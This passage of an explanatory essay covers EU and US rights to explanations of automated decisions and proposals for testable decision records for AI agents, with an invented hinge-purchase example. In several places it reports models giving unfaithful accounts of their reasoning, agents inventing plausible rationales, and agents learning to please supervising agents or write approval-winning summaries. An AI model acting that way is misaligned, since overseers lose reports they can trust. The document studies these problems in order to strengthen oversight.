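The Court suggested that, for profiling like CK's, a national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This resembles counterfactual influence, applied to facts about the person. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), partly because a company can give them without revealing how its system works.

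The Court reasoned that people need to understand the reasons for a decision to use their rights effectively under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, which lets them contest certain automated decisions and give their own point of view. Scholars had disputed for years whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation at all. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017) that the binding articles promised only general information about how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the information must at least enable people to exercise their rights. The Court sided with the second view, finding "a genuine right to an explanation" that covers both the mechanism and the result.

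Lawyers still describe the ruling differently. Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025) says it requires detailed information on data and formulas. That goes too far on formulas, since the Court also quoted official guidelines under which a company need not disclose the full algorithm. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), emphasizes explaining which of a person's data the company used and how.

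The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check that the explanation is true. The Court confirmed that she can check whether the data about her are correct, and that Dun & Bradstreet must explain any difference between the "equal weighting" result and the actual one. But it did not require the company to give her everything needed to recalculate the score. The explanation must therefore be faithful, but the person who receives it may have to rely on someone else to check that it is.

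### Trade secrets and other people's data

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or personal data about others, the CJEU requires it to give the protected information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule, because the weighing has to happen case by case. Companies also cannot use secrecy as a reason to withhold all information.

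Using the expert's list to compare CK's score with those of people in similar circumstances would be a good way to catch a false explanation, but it could expose those people's finances. An authority could make the comparison and tell CK only whether it supported the explanation she was given. The Court said that, wherever possible, the person should receive information in a form that does not infringe anyone else's rights.

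The same approach could work for an agent's context. An operator might object to publishing its system prompt, and a colleague to sharing a list of memories that includes notes about their health. An inspector could read both in confidence and require the operator to disclose only the line or note that affected the decision. Some system prompts would not qualify as trade secrets anyway, because EU law protects information only if it is not readily accessible to people in the field, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been reasonably protected. An operator whose agent repeats its instructions to anyone who asks, as Grok did in February 2025, would struggle to meet that test.

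This arrangement is slow. More than five years passed between the 2019 ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment, which still left the Vienna court to decide what Dun & Bradstreet must tell her. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale had warned in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that most people lack the time, money and expertise to make much use of such a right. CK's case supports their warning, although companies can now follow the judgment without being sued.

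### When a score is already a decision

CK's right depended on an earlier case, because Dun & Bradstreet had only produced a score, while the phone company had refused the contract. That case was the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but, citing trade secrecy, refused to say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its business partners made the decisions.

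Article 22(1) applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. SCHUFA disputed the first condition. The Court held that calculating the score can itself be the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The calculation was automated, so it did not matter that a bank employee might have signed the refusal.

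The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank were treated as making a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from the agency, and the bank could not give one because it generally does not have the information. Like the bank, the manager with the forwarded sentence about supplier A is responsible for the decision but does not have the material behind the advice.

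Commentators disagree about how far the judgment reaches. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's briefing, describes it as a broad interpretation of Article 22(1). A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) found it less clear that a score is a decision, and pointed out that the Court relied on the referring court's account of how lenders behave. The same score might not count as a decision on different facts. If it does count, Article 22 prohibits it unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented.

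### A manager who follows the agent

Neither judgment concerned a language model, so applying them to agents requires interpretation. It also requires a different example, because a company that sells hinges is not a person with rights under the GDPR. Suppose the furniture factory uses an agent to sort 200 applications for warehouse jobs. The agent advises rejecting 160, and the manager rejects 158 of those.

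Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the agent's recommendation already looks like a decision, because software produces it, it evaluates people, the manager almost always follows it, and losing a chance of a job can affect someone significantly. But the high rate of agreement could mean either that the manager defers to the agent or that the manager reads every application and reaches the same conclusion. To find out which, the factory could give the manager the same 160 files, taken from an old recruitment round, without the recommendations. If the manager then rejected 100, the agent's advice would account for about 58 of the 158 rejections. The CJEU did not require such a test or set a percentage at which someone "draws strongly" on a score.

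Another difference is that SCHUFA was a separate company that decided for itself how to calculate its scores. A factory that sets the criteria and runs the agent on its own applicants is probably responsible for the whole process, with the software company acting on its instructions. The applicant could then ask the factory directly, and the gap that troubled the Court would be smaller. The main question would instead be whether the manager's review was real. Under the European guidelines that the Court cited in CK's case, a review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result and does more than make a token gesture. A manager who sees one sentence per applicant has the authority to change the result but hardly enough information to assess it.

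If the manager reviews the files properly, Article 22 may not apply, and the right to an explanation in Article 15(1)(h) becomes doubtful. The applicant could still obtain the data about her. This gives a factory an awkward incentive to add a reviewer, because doing so can reduce what it must tell applicants. Only someone who examines how the reviewer works can tell whether the review is genuine.

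### Whether the explanation would reach the hidden inputs

The table applies the Court's standard to the kinds of material that an agent's answer usually leaves out. It covers a case where the recommendation counts as an automated decision and a rejected applicant asks for an explanation. How the standard applies to each kind of material is inferred from the judgment and is not settled law.

| Hidden input | Invented example | What a lawful explanation would probably need |
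|---|---|---|
| System prompt | "Prefer applicants from our partner agencies" | The preference, if it affected the result, though not the exact wording |
| Memory about the applicant | "Arrived late for a trial shift in March" | The fact that the agent used it; she can also ask for the entry itself |
| Memory about a colleague | "Likes people who have worked in small firms" | The preference, if it affected the result, though not whose it was |
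| Retrieved page | A news story about another woman with the same name | The fact that the agent used it, and where it came from if known |
| Tendency learned in training | Favouring graduates of certain schools | The tendency, if anyone has discovered it |

The partner preference is the most contestable of these, because a lawyer for the factory could argue that it is a general setting, not data about the applicant, and that the Court asked for a concise explanation instead of a list of every step. But the preference uses a fact about her, which is the agency she came through. If that fact decided the result, an explanation that mentioned only her experience would not describe the principles "actually applied".

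Explaining what would have changed the result does not necessarily solve this. Perhaps the applicant would have been shortlisted with two more years of experience, or with her present experience if a partner agency had sent her. A factory that could choose which of these to tell her would have an obvious reason to choose the first. The Court said a national court could accept this form of explanation, but did not say which changes a company must report.

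The factory also cannot meet its duty just by asking the agent for its reasons and passing them on. In the hint tests, models often left out what had changed their answers. The factory could therefore breach the GDPR by passing on a fluent answer about experience and references, even if it believed that answer. To find out what the agent actually applied, the factory would need to rerun it, which is possible only if the factory has kept the agent's inputs.

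### Logs, oversight and explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties that could make some of this material available. They apply mainly to high-risk systems, which include those for recruitment and for assessing people's credit, but not those for buying hinges. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, from the deployer, which uses it at work. In the recruitment example, the software company is probably the provider and the factory the deployer.

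| Article | Main duty | Start date for uses such as hiring and credit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Systems must be able to record events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 | Providers must give deployers the information they need to interpret the output | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | Providers must design systems so that people can oversee them effectively | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployers must appoint competent overseers, keep logs and tell people that they are subject to the system | 2 December 2027 |
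| 86 | Deployers must explain the system's role in a decision to a person it affects adversely | 2 August 2026 |

The later dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26, but did not change the wording of those four articles. According to the National Law Review, the obligations for systems such as credit assessment would otherwise have begun on 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in a later chapter and was not postponed. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act, shows that provisions without their own date apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for companies, gives the same timetable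 but does not discuss Article 86.

The right to an explanation has formally begun, but perhaps almost nobody can use it. The Omnibus also rewrote Article 111(2). If a high-risk system is already on the market when Chapter III starts to apply, the Act now covers companies only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. If the date meant is 2 December 2027, a hiring agent on sale today is exempt from Article 86 unless its design changes significantly after then. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030 regardless. Article 86 could also be read as covering such an agent, because some parts of Chapter III started earlier, and a court might think that a rule about redesigning products should not delay a right to an explanation. On the plain wording, though, a rejected applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR for now.

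Once Article 86 takes effect, it will close one gap in the GDPR. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so the applicant keeps her right even if a manager reviews each file properly. She can ask what role the system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. Those elements would seem to include a partner preference that ruled her out, but not a web page that the agent read and ignored.

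But the duty falls on the factory, which may not know about the preference. The bank in SCHUFA had the same problem. Article 13 is meant to help by making the software company supply instructions that describe the system's capabilities and limits and how to interpret its output. An undisclosed preference for partner agencies would make the output hard to interpret, so there is a good argument that the instructions must mention it. They could not mention a memory entry from one colleague's account, because the company writes them for all its customers. Article 13 also does not require the company to supply instructions for a hiring system until December 2027.

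The logs may not fill the gap either. Article 12 requires logging that helps people spot risks and monitor the system, but it prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. A hiring agent's log could record that a search took place without keeping the page it found. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. CK's dispute lasted many times longer, and a factory that deletes its logs after six months could no longer rerun the case faithfully.

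Article 14 deals most directly with the manager's situation. The design must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, particularly when the system gives recommendations to human decision-makers. But the manager may know that people trust agents too readily and still have no reason to doubt this recommendation. The experiments on explanations suggest that adding the agent's reasons could make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

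### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders work under an older and narrower rule. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application to give its specific reasons, or to tell the applicant that they can ask for them. This applies whether a person, a formula or a language model made the decision, and whether the applicant is an individual or a business. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. In the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's view, set out in a 2022 circular, having a model too complex to explain does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. The circular is only guidance, which the bureau can withdraw, but the duty to give specific reasons is in the Act itself.

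These reasons can be much thinner than what CK may require. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that more than four are unlikely to help, and a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying how long would have been enough. The commentary is stricter about faithfulness. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered and include every principal reason for the refusal. In the commentary's own example, a lender that scored the age of an applicant's car has to state that factor, even if the applicant cannot see what an old car has to do with repaying a loan.

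## Decision records that a second reader can test

When an American lender must give reasons, it need not say what would have changed its answer. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes a stricter rule for AI agents. With every consequential choice, an agent should state the condition that would have changed it, in a form that someone else can test. For the hinge contract, the condition might be "if supplier B quotes less than 90 cents a hinge, choose B".

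The proposal rests on a distinction between two uses of language in delegating work. "Cybernetic" language, in Lumbroso's narrow sense, gets someone to act, as an order to sign with supplier A does. "Epistemic" language gives them an understanding they can check against the facts, such as how A's price compares with B's. Both uses are legitimate, but an agent can also produce text that looks like an explanation and serves only to win approval.

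Lumbroso's example is a coding agent that has to reconcile two conflicting versions of a file and reports that it kept the newer one. A reader can't tell from this report whether it is a true account or was written to head off questions. It would be more useful if it added that the older version still referred to a part of the system that no longer exists. A reader could check this against the code, and the same reasoning would have favoured the older version if the newer one had the fault. Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible and faithful explanations covers similar ground, but Lumbroso asks only whether someone can predict from the written record what the agent would do, without trying to recover what the model computed.

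### A record for the hinge contract

Lumbroso's record has five parts. The prices here are invented, like the rest of the hinge case.

| Part | What it contains | Hinge contract |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The alternatives considered | A at 90 cents a hinge; B at 96 cents; C set aside because it publishes no prices |
| Recommendation | The choice, and who made it | A, chosen by the purchasing agent |
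| Rationale | Why that option is better | A and B both hold the certificate and can deliver by the 30th, and A is cheaper |
| Confidence | How sure the agent is, and why | Medium, because B's price is last year's |
| Falsifier | What would change the choice | Choose B if its current price is below 90 cents |

The manager can do much more with this record than with the forwarded sentence. One call to supplier B would settle whether the condition applies, and another could get a quote from C. But this works only if the agent noted the failed price lookup. If it treated last year's price like any other figure, the confidence entry might just be "high".

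The falsifier is also easy to get wrong. Lumbroso checked ten that he and his collaborators had written in live use, and all ten described the consequences of reversing the decision rather than the conditions that would justify reversing it. In the hinge case, that would be something like "if this is wrong, we lose a month finding another supplier". This may be true, but it doesn't tell the manager when to choose B. A reader might still work out a condition from the rationale. But since the convention's inventor and his collaborators made this mistake all ten times, an agent probably needs more than a box to fill in.

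### Removing the March entry

A condition written in the record may be wrong, so Lumbroso proposes a "reconstruction test". First, a person or model that took no part in the work reads the record and predicts whether some change in circumstances would alter the choice. Then someone gives the original brief to the same version of the same model twice, once unchanged and once with that change, and compares the choices. Neither run includes the record, so the model cannot just follow its own stated condition.

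His worked example is about how a mobile app keeps its users logged in. The record recommends digital passes that the app renews from time to time. The recommendation would change to sessions stored on a server if a security review required the power to cancel a login at once, or if a website replaced the app. A reader should predict a switch in either case, and no switch if only the app's colours change. The outcome is harder to predict if a website is added alongside the app, because the falsifier does not cover that case and the reader has to infer from the rationale that the choice is open again.

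For the hinges, a tester could lower supplier B's price or remove the March entry.

| Alteration | Prediction from the record | If the agent switches to B | If the agent stays with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's price falls to 85 cents | Switch to B | The prediction was right | The stated condition may be empty |
| The March entry is gone | Stay with A | Something missing from the record may have mattered | The prediction was right |

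In the earlier invented test, the agent recommended A in 70 of 100 runs with the March entry and 30 of 100 without it. Nothing in the record suggests that past dealings mattered, so its prediction fails. As before, the reruns measure counterfactual influence, but now the result can contradict a written prediction. The tester needs many runs with and without the entry because the agent's choice varies from run to run. A mismatch can also come from unstable behaviour or context that the reruns lacked, so Lumbroso treats it as a reason to investigate.

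A record can also pass the test and still leave out what mattered. Suppose the tester changes only B's price, and the agent switches to B as predicted. The record passes, but the March memory entry is still hidden. A second reader who has only the record would not think to remove a memory they don't know about, so whoever chooses the alterations needs to see the full context.

The reruns need that context too. Lumbroso's convention keeps the original brief word for word, but if the brief is only the colleague's request, both runs will lack the March entry. The agent would then recommend A only about 30% of the time, even in the unchanged version. Lumbroso would report this failure to reproduce the original choice separately. The failure would suggest that something was missing, but wouldn't identify it.

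The test also can't detect a false premise that every run shares. If each rerun uses last year's price for B, the agent may behave as predicted and still recommend the wrong supplier.

### Records of where data came from

Provenance records, which trace where data came from, could fill some of these gaps. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium published PROV, a standard for describing data, the activities that used or produced it, and the people or software responsible. In the hinge case, a PROV record could link the recommendation to a price comparison, and the comparison to a price for supplier B dated last year. It could also list A's product page and the March entry as inputs. If the software created these links automatically, the manager could find the old price without relying on the agent to mention it.

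Like any list of inputs, though, a PROV record would not show the manager whether the March entry had mattered or how cheap B would have to be to win. Lumbroso points out that a standard format, including his own convention, does not settle whether the contents describe the decision or only make it look justified.

The tester could use the two kinds of record together, with the provenance record as a list of things to remove or correct and the decision record as a source of predictions about what should happen. The list would also need to include the partner instruction, or the tester would leave it in every run.

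### The evidence from Lumbroso's own projects

Lumbroso has not yet run the reconstruction test on any of the cases in his paper, including the login example. He has more than a thousand records from about seventy projects that he could try it on. The evidence so far is mainly three episodes from his own work with AI systems.

In the first case, Lumbroso described a problem with his lecture slides in one sentence, and within three minutes an AI system had built a strip that showed his place in the talk. The system could draw on design notes he had written earlier. In the second, several AI systems built a mobile app and gave reasons for each choice. Lumbroso could test whether the app did what he wanted, but he did not know the programming language, so he could only read and question the technical reasons. In the third, a model set up a software project in an afternoon and left him six decision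 records with open questions, which he answered from his phone. One of his answers later led the model to find a bug in its own code.

These episodes show that one experienced person could work this way without much delay, but not that the records improved the results. Lumbroso acknowledges that a skilled user with a capable model might have done as well without them.

A fourth case comes from the public repository of a widely used disk-cleanup tool that Lumbroso maintains. In September 2026, a draft decision record recommended turning off one of the tool's options by default. A collaborator checked the code and found that the option had been off by default since 2022. The final record includes both the mistake and the correction. The written premise gave the collaborator something specific to check, but a careful reviewer might have looked at the code anyway, and Lumbroso does not claim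 that the mistake was caught because of the record.

### Virginia's checked box

Lumbroso contrasts this with Virginia, where judges received a recommendation and did not have to explain what they did with it. In July 2002, courts across the state began scoring people convicted of drug, larceny and fraud offences on how likely they were to commit another felony. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) report in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that if the score was low enough, the cover sheet had a checked box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". To find the score itself, the judge had to look through the worksheets behind the cover sheet.

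Judges had to justify a sentence in writing only if it fell outside the official guidelines. For low-risk defendants, the guidelines now allowed both the usual sentence and an alternative such as probation, so a judge could follow or ignore the recommendation without giving a reason.

The box influenced judges. Defendants who scored just low enough to get the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Still, fewer than half of those recommended for an alternative received one. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report no detectable improvement in public safety or drop in incarceration.

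Judges also departed from the scores in consistent ways. According to the study's *Online Appendix* (2023), Black defendants received sentences roughly 12% to 27% longer than other defendants with the same risk score. The lower figure also accounts for the judge and the sentence the guidelines recommended. Lumbroso gives 12–24%, apparently because he reads the study's logarithmic estimates directly as percentages. Young defendants received sentences about a quarter shorter. The racial gap did not change significantly when the state adopted the scores, so the study does not show that the scores caused it.

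Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a separate study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. When the score favoured an alternative to jail, judges were less likely to grant it to Black defendants, whose jail terms were about a month longer on average.

Leniency towards the young may have been deliberate, since courts have long treated youth as a reason to blame someone less. Researchers could find the pattern across thousands of cases, but nobody could establish what had decided any one of them, because judges did not have to record reasons for these choices. Some courts do require judges to explain their decisions. Lumbroso cites a 1980 case in which New Jersey's Supreme Court reversed a judgment because the judge had not explained how he arrived at the sum he awarded.

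The Virginia study does not show that written reasons would have narrowed the racial gap. A judge could have written an acceptable reason for a biased sentence, and nobody can repeat the sentencing before the same judge with only the defendant's race changed. An operator can rerun an agent without the March entry, so an agent's stated reasons are easier to test than a judge's.

### How developers supervise agents

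Software developers have more experience supervising agents than most people. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it and reviewed the results. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, perhaps because they had divided the work into small tasks that it finished quickly.

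Some developers read every line of the agent's code, but many assumed that the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the rest. They also trusted the agent when they lacked the knowledge to check its work. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

A decision record could encourage the same shortcuts. A reviewer who treats a plan as a reliable account of what the agent did may treat a tidy record the same way. But a record could help with another problem from the interviews. One developer complained that an agent would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere in the same project. An agent with a record of the first decision in its context would be less likely to contradict it by accident.

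*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they are approving, which is known as approval fatigue. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success in training, models may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careless approval even more likely. This is a position paper, and the feedback loop it describes is a possibility that the researchers have not measured.

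One of their remedies is to ask reviewers at important moments what evidence would change their minds, which puts Lumbroso's falsifier question to the human. Another is to plant known errors in the agent's work and see whether reviewers catch them. If the manager approved a hinge comparison with two prices deliberately swapped, the factory would learn that the manager's approval was weak evidence that a comparison was correct.

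### When one agent's summary feeds another

Approval can also mean little when agents check each other's work. Suppose one agent looks up prices, falls back on last year's figure for supplier B, and reports only "B: 96 cents". A second agent compares the suppliers and recommends A. A third confirms that the recommendation follows from the comparison. The manager hears that three agents worked on the purchase and none objected, but the second and third agents were never told that B's price was from last year.

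If all three agents had seen the failed lookup, and each independently had a 50% chance of missing the problem, all three would miss it one time in eight. But the second and third agents saw only the summary, so only the first could have noticed the problem, and the chance of missing it is one in two. The third agent's approval is accurate for the figures it received, in which A is cheaper.

Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, warn that people may take agreement among agents as evidence that an answer is right, and may trust an agent more because it is labelled a specialist. One developer in the interviews gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers matched. That is reasonable if the agents make different mistakes, but if both relied on supplier A's product page, their agreement is little extra evidence that the answer is right.

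Jang and Sundar propose three kinds of explanation for agents. An action-process explanation lists the steps the system took, in order, and which sub-agent took each one. An uncertainty explanation covers what the system assumed and where it may be wrong. A coordination explanation covers how the agents divided the work, whether they relied on the same sources and how they settled disagreements. Lumbroso's record has a place for uncertainty but none for coordination, so the manager could not tell that two of the three agents had never seen the price lookup. Jang and Sundar have not tested their proposal on users, and they warn that too much explanation can overwhelm people.

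Lumbroso also argues, without data, that in long chains an agent that succeeds whenever the agent above it approves its work may learn what that agent accepts, which is not quite the same as doing the job well. The difference can grow with each layer. He proposes passing the checkable reason along with the conclusion. If the first agent had reported "B: 96 cents, from last year's list, because the lookup failed", the third agent or the manager could have objected without trusting any agent in between.

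### Invented reasons, busy reviewers and private logs

An agent could choose a supplier for one reason and record another. The hint tests, and Lerner and Tetlock's review of how people justify past choices, make this a serious worry. Lumbroso accepts that agents may fill in the rationale with whatever sounds right. The reconstruction test can expose a made-up condition if it fails to predict what the agent does. But if the agent reliably switches to B below 90 cents, the manager can use that rule even if it played no part in the original choice, though only for the kinds of change that someone has tested.

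Reviewers also lack the time to test every record. Lumbroso suggests writing records continuously and testing only a sample. If one record in ten omits a deciding influence, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one such record (1 − 0.9²⁰). Each test takes many reruns, but software can do most of that work. The operator would learn how reliable its agent's records are in general, but a manager whose contract was not sampled would still have an untested record. Someone also has to define which choices are consequential, because an agent that treats dropping supplier C as a minor step may leave no record of it.

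Privacy is harder to deal with, because the tester needs the full context, which could include another supplier's confidential prices and the colleague's private memories. If one of those memories determined the choice, a good decision record might have to name it. The operator could run the tests itself and release only the predictions and results. But unless an independent auditor checked them in confidence, the manager would have to trust an operator that may earn money from the partner programme. Checks on the reviewers also raise privacy problems. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking how long people spend on approvals is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge their performance.

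The risk of a leak grows the longer an operator keeps the full context, but nobody can run the test once the context is deleted. The test also needs the same version of the model, which the provider may withdraw long before a three-year hinge contract ends. For a contract like this one, the best time to run the test is before the manager signs.
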